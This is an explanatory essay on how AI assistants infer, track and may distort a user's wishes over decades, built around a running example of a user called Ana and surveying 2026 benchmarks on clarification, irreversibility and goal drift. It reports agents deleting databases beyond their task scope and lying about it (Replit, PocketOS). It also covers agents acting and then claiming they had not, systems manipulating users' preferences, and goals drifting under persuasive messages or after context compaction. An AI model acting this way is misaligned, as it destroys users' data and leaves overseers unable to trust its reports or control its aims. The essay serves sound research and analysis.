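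Confidence at this level is hard to test against the assistant's record. By the same calculation as for the 500 sorted messages, the assistant would have to make about 600 similar decisions without a mistake to show an error rate below 0.5 per cent. Ana's routine letters could provide that many, but she makes large decisions too rarely.

One remedy is to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the assistant's model of Ana is so bad that its choice is no better than a coin toss. This adds 0.02 × 0.5 × L to the expected loss of acting, which is 0.05 for the repairable loss and 2 for the permanent one. With c = 1, the assistant should then ask before risking the permanent loss, however high p is, while its routine work hardly changes. The assistant can't get the 2 per cent from that model, so someone has to estimate it from experience with other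 people and other assistants.

The assistant also infers the loss L. If it treats old letters as clutter, it will estimate the loss from deleting them as close to zero, and will delete them without asking even if it is unsure whether Ana wants them gone.

### Choosing questions by what the answer would change

The rule assumes that one question settles everything, but an assistant usually has to decide what to ask. In a method published in September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, choose questions by their *value of information*, which is how much the answer should improve what the assistant does next. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows:

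1. A language model proposes several things that the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each possible question, the system simulates the answers that a user with each of these wishes would give. It updates the weights after each answer and estimates the value of the best action it could then take.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
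4. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

Suppose Ana's assistant is choosing between a quiet hotel and one near the station, and thinks she is equally likely to want either. It also doesn't know whether she is travelling for work or pleasure, but that doesn't affect which hotel she wants. The right hotel is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and each question the assistant asks subtracts 1.

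| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Books now | 5 |
| Asks whether quiet or location matters more, then books | 9 |
| Asks whether the trip is for work or pleasure, then books | 4 |

Each answer would remove the same amount of uncertainty, so an assistant that only tried to reduce uncertainty could ask either question. The question that affects the booking has the higher value of information.

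Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated household where an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for another group's model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, two methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning, which suggests that more reasoning doesn't by itself make an assistant more likely to check.

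REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. This is sensible for a draft letter, but once the letter is in the post, Ana's correction comes too late. The method can account for this if its estimates of value include the permanent loss. The experiments did not test that, because scores ran from 0 to 1 and a disaster could score no lower than an ordinary failure. They also used simulated users, and the system looked only one question ahead.

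### Values that the objective leaves out

Asking good questions doesn't protect something the assistant has no idea Ana values. Hadfield-Menell's thesis showed that an optimiser tends to use up whatever its objective omits. For a world with limited resources, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low value for the principal.

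An example shows why conditions are needed. Suppose Ana divides 100 hours a month between paid work and friends, and the total value to her is the natural logarithm of her working hours plus the natural logarithm of her hours with friends. The assistant manages her calendar with an objective that counts only work.

| Hours of work | Hours with friends | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
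| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

As Ana's time with friends approaches zero, the value falls without limit. This happens because more work means less time with friends, the objective leaves out friends, the assistant never stops optimising, and no amount of work can make up for having no time with friends. If any of these is false, the loss may be limited. For instance, if we replace the logarithms with square roots, a life of only work is worth 10 to her, compared with 14.1 for the best division of her time. The loss would also be modest if the assistant stopped at 90 hours of work.

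The result is therefore most worrying for a very capable assistant that nobody interrupts. A low value need not be permanent. In the example, Ana could get everything back by changing her calendar, but real friends may stop calling after a few years.

Present-day agents show a milder version of the problem when people leave out a restriction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave agents 48 computer tasks with full instructions, then made the goal, context or restrictions ambiguous or left them out. They tested five models with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it. When the restrictions were ambiguous or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. The agents weren't optimising against the missing restrictions, and nobody could expect them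 to obey every unstated rule. The danger for Ana is that the finished work looks fine, so she has no reason to check whether the assistant opened private files to do it.

Huang and colleagues estimate that the questions the agents asked would have left most of these violations unresolved. An agent can finish a task without knowing about a restriction, so it may never reach a point where it has to ask.

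Revising the objective over time is one remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can also do better with an objective that refers to the full state of the world. Such an objective can discourage changes to things nobody thought to list.

### Learning what to leave alone

An assistant that doesn't know what matters to Ana can get some idea from the way she has already arranged her surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues use the state in which a robot finds its environment as evidence of what people want. An unbroken vase in a room where people walk about suggests that they have taken care to avoid it. The carpet tells the robot little, because it would look the same whether or not anyone minded walking on it. Their algorithm compares possible reward functions with this formula:

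P(state given reward) = sum over all past behaviours leading to that state of P(behaviour given reward)

Suppose a folder of old letters has survived five clear-outs of Ana's computer, and her assistant has never seen her open it. If she valued the folder, she would keep it with probability 0.95 each time, and if she were indifferent, with probability 0.5. The chance that it survives all five is 0.77 if she values it and 0.03 if she doesn't. An assistant that started out thinking the two equally likely would be 96 per cent sure that she values it.

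The inference takes little extra effort from Ana because she has already done the work. It also helps explain why doing nothing is a tempting default, because people have usually arranged things to suit themselves and a careless action is more likely to spoil the arrangement than improve it. The weakness is that the assistant still needs a model of how she behaved in the past. A pile of unopened pension letters has also survived for years, and an assistant that treats the pile as a deliberate arrangement will leave it alone.

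Considering every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training neural networks to simulate a person's actions backwards from the present state. In simulations of moving robots, the algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single state. But that state came from a policy that performed the skill optimally, and Ana's flat is not the result of optimal behaviour.

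Designers can also penalise *side effects*, which are changes the task doesn't require. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues base the penalty on which states the agent could still reach. The reachability of a state is

the average of γ^N under the policy that makes this average highest

where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is the average amount by which an action makes states less reachable than they would be if the agent had done nothing at that step.

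Suppose γ is 0.99 and the assistant is considering whether to delete Ana's letters. If it leaves them in their folder, the reachability of the state in which she has them is 1. If it moves them to the trash and restoring them takes two steps, the reachability is 0.98. If it deletes them permanently, the reachability is 0. The penalty for permanent deletion is therefore about fifty times the penalty for moving them to the trash, at least for this one state. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever getting back matters, so a repair that takes thirty years counts the same as one that takes a minute.

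The method protects things that nobody has thought to mention, which helps when the inferred objective is incomplete. But unless someone weights the states by importance, permanently deleting an advertisement counts as much as deleting a letter from Ana's daughter. Many useful actions, such as posting a letter or paying a bill, are irreversible, so a large penalty can stop the assistant from doing its job, while a small one may not prevent much harm. The method also compares the assistant's actions with doing nothing, so it doesn't penalise the assistant for letting the pension deadline pass.

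Calculating reachability for every state is also impossible in a world as large as Ana's. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues tested a related method, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Using just one randomly generated goal for the penalty reduced side effects in SafeLife, a game full of fragile moving patterns. This is useful because nobody has to list everything worth protecting, but an assistant with access to a bank account faces much more varied risks than an agent in the game.

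### Do agents take more care when an action is permanent?

In tests from 2026, when someone described an action and asked language models whether they should take it, whether the action could be undone affected their answers. When the models carried out the work themselves, irreversibility often had little or no effect on what they did.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each pair designed to differ in one feature. In twelve pairs, that feature was whether the user could undo the action. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. But 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility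 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed, so these figures are only rough estimates of the effect.

The same ten models all asked the user less often when they had to do the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The two settings differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop is unclear. Even so, Ana shouldn't judge how careful her assistant is by asking it what it would do.

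Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied agents that could act without asking for confirmation. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, contains 69 kinds of task involved in running software systems, such as deleting old files or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems where nobody could undo it. They tested five combinations of model and harness.

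Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). Unclear targets had a much larger effect. When agents acted, the share of runs in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 per cent with the clearest targets to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest. Across the five combinations, between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of the runs in which agents acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. The finding about irreversibility is limited because only the wording of the instruction signalled the danger, and two of the three models were small. Still, an assistant that ignores such wording would also miss much of what Ana says about how important a task is.

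*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask. The best model got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. In the tasks where they should refuse or ask, models did so correctly in 58.5 per cent of those that involved changing something and 61.8 per cent of those that only required information. These results give no sign that models take extra care before making changes. They are indirect evidence about permanent harm, because many changes can be reversed.

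An agent also has to hold back early enough. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. Such a claim could make a repairable mistake permanent, because the user would have no reason to look for the mistake.

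An agent's caution also depends on what its tools show it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation. Sometimes two reservations matched the name. The table shows how often agents cancelled one without knowing which one the user meant, and the result when only one matched.

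| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two reservations, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models had clearly improved, since they always looked up the second reservation when they saw the count. But they could not respond to a problem that the search results did not show. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the available searches return the same results whether there are one or two matching records, any agent is equally likely to act before asking in both cases. Making the agent more cautious in general also makes it ask more often when there is only one record.

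In a simulated shop where two customers had the same name and postcode, the usual search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A modified tool that required the customer's street before returning any account prevented these errors. With it, agents completed about as many tasks as when there was only one such customer. This worked because the simulated customers knew their street and gave it truthfully.

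Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action. Agents that had held back now acted more often, so irreversibility did affect them. Acting first can be reasonable if the agent tells the user about its doubt while there is still time to undo the action. But of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. If Ana's assistant cancels the wrong booking without telling her, she won't know to undo it.

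Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame this eagerness to act partly on how developers train and test agents. Many benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that verifies it. An agent that stops to ask may get no points. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on how the tests are scored rather than on an experiment that changed the incentives.

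Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check outside the model that blocks an action if information, evidence or permission is missing. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. Clear rules can also help. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy about when to ask, their accuracy was at least 97.3 per cent. Ana could therefore tell her assistant to ask before permanently deleting anything, which is much easier than explaining which letters matter to her.

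### Two losses of data

Agents have already destroyed data outside the laboratory, though not always because they misunderstood what someone wanted. In 2025 Business Insider reported that the head of Replit, a company that sells an AI coding agent, had apologised after the agent wiped a company's code base during a test run and lied about it. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to make any changes, so this was mainly a failure to follow an instruction, not a wrong inference from his behaviour. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the deleted database. If he had believed it, he might not have tried to recover the data.

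A data loss at PocketOS in 2026 is closer to an error of inference. Ji and colleagues cite a report that a coding agent, while working on a task in the company's staging environment (a test copy of its system), acted on the live system and deleted the company's database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The user meant the task to cover only the test system, but the instruction didn't enforce this limit.

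The agent was therefore wrong about the scope of its task. It didn't need a subtle theory of the company's values to know that the company wanted to keep its database, and a better estimate of those values might not have prevented the loss. If the agent had not had access to the backups, the company could have restored the database, whatever else the agent misunderstood. Ana could likewise keep a copy of her letters that her assistant cannot delete.

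## What if the person's goals change?

For ten years, Ana accepted most of the work trips her colleagues offered her. At forty-five, she starts turning them down. Her calendar doesn't show whether she is tired this spring or has had enough of travelling, so her assistant has to decide how much weight to give her earlier choices. If it weighs them all fully, it will keep assuming she wants to travel even if her goals have changed, but if it discounts them too quickly, it will mistake passing moods for new goals.

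Suppose she is offered one trip a week. She accepted 416 of the first 520 (80 per cent) and has refused all 13 in the last three months. If every week counts equally, the estimated chance that she wants the next trip is 416/533, or 78 per cent. She would have to refuse every trip for six years before the estimate fell to 50 per cent.

The usual remedy is to give older evidence less weight. If evidence has a half-life of h weeks, a choice made t weeks ago has weight

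2^(−t/h)

The table shows the estimate after her three months of refusals. For comparison, it shows what the estimate would be if she had refused only four offers, during one bad month, and still wanted to travel.

| Half-life | After three months of refusals | After one bad month |
|---|---|---|
| None (all weeks equal) | 78% | 79% |
| One year | 67% | 76% |
| Three months | 40% | 65% |
| Four weeks | 8% | 40% |

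If the assistant accepts trips whenever the estimate is above 50 per cent, it notices the real change too late with a half-life of a year. With a half-life of four weeks, one bad month makes it refuse trips she wants. Three months works in both cases. But it would be a poor choice for her summer holidays, because last year's holiday would count only a sixteenth as much as this year's. The assistant would then learn little more from ten years of holidays than from the latest one.

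A person's goals change at different rates, so no single half-life suits them all. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger or a shortage of money can quickly make people less patient, while identities and values usually last for years. Even these shift over time, and older people, for example, tend to care more about close relationships. If an assistant could tell Ana's whims from her commitments, it could forget the whims faster.

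The assistant could also allow for abrupt changes. If Ana still wanted 80 per cent of trips and each week were independent, the chance of 13 refusals in a row would be less than one in a billion, so the assistant should suspect that something has changed. But a long illness would produce the same refusals as a change of goals, so the assistant would do better to ask her.

### When the assistant changes what the person wants

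So far, Ana's wishes have changed without the assistant's influence. The problem is harder if the assistant influences the wishes it then satisfies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

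Their model is a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Like an assistance game, it has states, actions and a reward function that depends on θ. But θ now stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and it can change. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next θ as well as each next state, and both depend on what the assistant does:

T(next state, next θ given state, θ, action)

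The same person may therefore score the same event differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each showing at −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each showing at 100. Suppose the system shows him three.

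| Whose wishes count | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a change in someone's goals is corruption or education. Most people would say that Bob's original wishes should count, but the same numbers could apply to a child who hates her first piano lesson and then comes to love playing, and we might well side with her later self.

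Siding with the earlier self is not always safe either. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, it will act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his wishes every year might not help, because each year he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

An assistant that follows someone's original wishes can cause those wishes to change. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet, then keep him one even though he is miserable.

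Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to whose wishes should count.

| Notion | Wishes used to judge the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any influence she later approves of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock her in or make her later self miserable |
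| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping her wishes improve, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed on how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later effects | Makes the assistant less capable, and some bad influence works at once |
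| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD requires the assistant's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved according to one of these reward functions without becoming worse according to another. An assistant that paid Ana's bills on time would probably pass, but one that encouraged her to take up the piano might not, because she could come to regret the evenings she spent practising.

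Making the assistant look less far ahead is only a partial solution. Under real-time reward, converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so a system that looked two steps ahead would gain nothing by it. But clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system needs to look further ahead to account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues also analyse a simple case with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward and looks far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average reward afterwards would be higher than any policy could achieve without it.

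They conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This is a convincing warning against relying on any one formula, but small invented examples can't show how often real assistants would go wrong. However, the examples assume that the system knows all the person's possible wishes and how they change, so collecting more data wouldn't resolve the conflict between those wishes.

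Several of the notions also depend on knowing what would happen if the assistant did nothing. For Ana, doing nothing could mean switching the assistant off today or never having had it, and after ten years nobody knows what she would have been like without it.

### What researchers have measured

There is less evidence about how much AI systems change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts. This is good evidence of influence, but a change in the emotions people express is not the same as a change in what they want.

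In another study that they cite, researchers randomly assigned people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. These people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The change in polarisation is closer to a change in values. However, the study measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, including posts by friends, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the algorithms that select posts.

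Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. People may choose similar things only because they see similar things. More recent work found that generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made it less varied from person to person. People's tastes may have changed, or they may just have used the same tool.

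None of these studies followed people and their personal assistants for years, so they give little idea of how much Ana's assistant would change her. A better experiment would compare people with and without an assistant, because everyone's wishes change somewhat anyway. Measuring those wishes would also be difficult, because wording can affect people's answers. Kanwal and Tran describe a classic result in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers gave its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate.

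### Whose wishes should count?

If Ana's assistant follows her present wishes, it respects her freedom to change her mind, but it may be acting on a passing mood. Her later wishes matter because she will live with the results, but the assistant may help to create those wishes. It could instead consider her reflective wishes, meaning what she would want if she knew more and thought for longer, or the wishes of the person she aspires to be.

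Following a person's reflective wishes works well when their goals change because of new information. If Ana turns down trips because she wrongly thinks they no longer help her career, the assistant can tell her the facts. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that some changes make a person neither better informed nor more rational. Ana may simply have come to care more about being at home. Averaging the wishes of her past, present and future selves wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody would have to decide how much weight each self gets. It would also treat her as a series of separate people.

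Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the norms of its role instead of trying to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant is aware that it may be wrong about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know the answer. It lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it refuses to harm others for her. Developers could train it on people's judgements about good assistance, and it would still learn Ana's preferences as information about how to help her. If Ana were offered a trip, it might tell her that she had refused the last 13 and ask what she wanted to do.

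This proposal relies on distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence, which the eight notions failed to do. It might also let other people's standards override Ana's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and that raters of chat assistants already judge answers by norms such as helpfulness and harmlessness. This answer is reasonable for flattery or an outright lie, which a rater can spot in a conversation, but less convincing for thousands of small nudges over thirty years, each of which might look harmless.

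In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) proposes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to be. Its advice aims to bring the two closer together. The main difficulty, which Lang calls the *Anchoring Problem*, is that the adviser may keep relying on values its user has outgrown, or accept every excuse as a new value.

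Suppose Ana says she wants to stop smoking, and later tells the adviser that this isn't one of her goals. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her mind, or she may be excusing a lapse. Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which Ana and the adviser give each other reasons as they discuss which explanation is right. The adviser asks for a fuller explanation when a change is large and sudden, and leaves its models unchanged if the right explanation is still unclear. Guilt suggests a lapse, and a feeling that the old goal is no longer hers suggests a real change, but neither is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but his new sympathy for Jim was a better guide than the beliefs behind his guilt.

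Lang takes seriously the worry that people will trust such an adviser too much and let it determine their values. He replies that all advice influences people, that users can choose how the adviser interacts with them, and that it can be cautious by default. The last two are useful safeguards, but the people who most need a cautious adviser may be the least likely to choose one.

A system that acts as well as advises raises another problem. Lang says that Ana would only have to explain that her values had changed, not prove that the new ones were better, and that the adviser would not veto her decisions. But if her assistant controls her bank account and won't update its model until she persuades it, it can in effect veto them. It would be safer for the assistant to question her but still carry out her instructions.

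Kanwal and Tran would put limits on the influence itself. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that stay within certain constraints. One constraint limits the conflict between different layers of her preferences, such as her immediate wants, practical goals and deeper values:

sum over all steps t of γ^t × conflict between layers at step t ≤ a fixed limit

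If Ana took on extra work to support her family and then never saw them, the conflict would be high. Another constraint limits how much Ana, looking back at the end, would reject what happened.

These two constraints would not protect Bob, because by the end he approves of his conversion, and a contented fanatic may have little inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and how far a system may shift someone's beliefs and preferences. Whether that would protect Bob depends on where people set those limits. A strict limit could block education and therapy, while a loose one could allow Bob's conversion. They call their model a sketch, and it doesn't yet include the numbers a designer would need.

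In the essay *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025), a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes a language model that emulates one user. It would train on the user's emails, notes and past conversations, and learn permanently from each correction. Gwern expects it to ask many questions at first when it is unsure, and eventually only a few hard ones a day. Ana's model would answer letters roughly as she would, but with more time and effort than she could spare.

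This proposal seems to avoid the question of whose wishes count, since the model can always ask Ana. Gwern argues that designers need not stop a model's values from drifting, only keep the drift too slow to matter much within one lifetime. But if just 1 per cent of the model's remaining original judgements changed each year, about 26 per cent would have changed after thirty years.

More seriously, the model learns from the past and may then reproduce it. Once it writes most of Ana's letters, much of the new evidence about how she writes will be its own work, which she may have approved without much thought. Gwern answers that good questions can reveal things that daily records do not, and that the user's main job is to develop her own ideals and give the model something new to learn. This might work for someone who enjoys answering hard questions about herself, but Ana got an assistant partly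 to have fewer things to think about. The proposal also remains untested. Gwern was exploring a first prototype in the summer of 2026, and accepts that such models would not solve the wider problem of AI alignment.

### Inferences that make themselves true

If a person adapts to an assistant's false belief about her, the belief can become true and the evidence of the mistake can disappear. Suppose Ana's employer used to put her in chain hotels, and her assistant infers that she likes them. In fact, she values a stay in a chain 1 less than a stay in a small family hotel. The assistant books only chains, and each stay makes chains more familiar and raises their value to her by 0.1. If she chose for herself by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the results would be as follows.

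| Stays in chains | Value of a chain compared with a small hotel | Chance that she chooses a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |

When the assistant checks its inference after twenty stays by letting her choose, she will probably choose a chain. If it assumes her wishes never change, it will conclude it was right from the beginning. Her choices now look the same as those of someone who had always preferred chains, so the assistant can't discover its mistake by watching her later bookings.

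The rate of 0.1 is invented, but people do adapt in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people's preferences adjust to the options available. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Those people chose for themselves, so the effect might be smaller when an assistant chooses for them. Still, Ana is most likely to leave a choice to her assistant when her preference is weak.

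A wrong inference can also change how someone sees herself. Lang warns that a user may accept a false claim about herself because she thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself, and the claim may then become self-fulfilling. If Ana's assistant keeps telling her that she can't bear financial risk, she may start to describe herself as cautious. Her answers to its questions would support its inference, even though the assistant had given her the idea.

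The assistant therefore needs to test its inferences before she adapts. If it had let her choose her first five hotels, she would have picked a small one between three and four times on average. A dated record of what she chose and said before the assistant began choosing for her would also help, and the permanent log that Gwern's model would keep could serve as one. The assistant could also occasionally leave a decision to her to see whether her wishes were changing, but this takes up her time and reveals less about her original wishes as she adapts.

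Even if the assistant finds the mistake, it isn't clear that it should try to reverse the effects. Ana may now like chain hotels, and sending her back to small ones would serve a preference she no longer has. The assistant should tell her what happened and let her decide. That is easy enough with hotels. But if the assistant had wrongly inferred that she preferred to be alone, and had declined invitations for years until she did, she would be making the decision with a preference for solitude that it had helped create.

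## Will the assistant's own goals hold steady over decades?

Suppose Ana's assistant used to accept most work trips on her behalf but starts declining them. It may have noticed that she is tired of travelling and updated its inferred objective, as it should. Or its own goal may have shifted from serving Ana to something else, such as keeping her calendar tidy. This second change is called *goal drift*. Ana sees the same behaviour in both cases.

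The two changes need different remedies. Suppose the assistant gives each option a score:

score = w × value to Ana + (1 − w) × tidiness of her calendar

An assistant that serves only Ana gives her wishes a weight of w = 1 and tidiness a weight of 0. Suppose accepting a trip is worth 10 to her and 0 for tidiness, while declining is worth 6 to her and 10 for tidiness. At w = 0.5, accepting scores 5 and declining scores 8, so the assistant declines even though it knows exactly what the trip is worth to her. Watching her for longer would improve its estimate of her wishes but would not change w. The assistant would keep accepting trips like this one until w fell below about 0.71, so its goal could drift a long way before it started declining them.

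If Ana notices that the assistant has started declining trips, she could test it by telling it that she still wants to travel. If it had only misread her, it would start accepting trips again, but if its goal had drifted, it might keep declining them or find other ways to keep her calendar empty.

Published tests don't separate the two changes either. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents PERSIST, a benchmark that tests whether a model retains information about a user despite ambiguity, conflict and social pressure. It does not determine when a real user has changed a long-term preference, so a high score doesn't prove that an assistant would follow Ana when her preferences changed.

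### Drift within one session

A model's goals can drift soonest within a single long session, where its recent experience may come to outweigh its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. A language model manages the portfolio, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives at the start) gives it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, representing three months of trading, the model receives new prices and buys or sells shares. Some shares suit its goal and others suit a competing goal, such as profit.

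The drift score is the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal under neutral conditions, minus the share it invests that way in the test. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

In one experiment, emails and news articles encouraged four models to pursue the competing goal for 30 steps, but never ordered them to change. All four drifted when the system prompt simply stated their goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when that goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell significantly when the prompt emphasised that this was the model's only goal. The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless or honest, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners.

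In another experiment, the model had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). When models drifted, they were worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones. Ana's assistant might similarly stop adding to a fund she no longer wanted but leave the existing money there.

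Arike and colleagues suspect that models drift because they copy patterns in their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

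Sixty-four steps represent sixteen years of trading, but the model worked through them in one session. If Ana's assistant handles 50 messages a day averaging 300 tokens each, it will process about 164 million tokens in thirty years, over 1,600 times as many as in a 100,000-token session. Longer tests exist, but they don't test goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of useless behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window (the text a model can take in at once) filling up.

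*ContextEcho* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in long programming sessions. Most of the 23 models it tested drifted substantially from their usual persona, some almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. The changes mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so they are weak evidence about goals. Both results are reasons to avoid extrapolating linearly from a short test to thirty years, since failures can come early, late or all at once.

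### Memory and further training

No context window could hold thirty years of Ana's letters, so the software around the model *compacts* the history from time to time, replacing older material with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that this can remove standing instructions. Each agent was given a rule, such as not to make purchases above $100, then did a series of harmless tasks, and was then asked to do something that broke the rule. None of the seven models tested broke a rule that was still in the context window, but after one round of compaction they did so in 30 per cent of runs.

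Whether the agents broke the rule depended on the summary. They never broke it when a judge model found that the summary had kept it, but they broke it 38 per cent of the time when it was missing. One model, GLM-5.1, seemed unaffected until Chen gave it a summary written by a different model, after which it broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs. Ana's assistant could therefore become less reliable if its supplier changed the component that writes summaries, even if the model that makes the decisions stayed the same.

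Compaction raised violations of rules particular to one organisation by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, by only 6, because models already tend to refuse harmful requests without being told. Ana's rule, "always ask before you turn down my neighbour", is likely to be vulnerable too, since models don't learn rules like it in general training.

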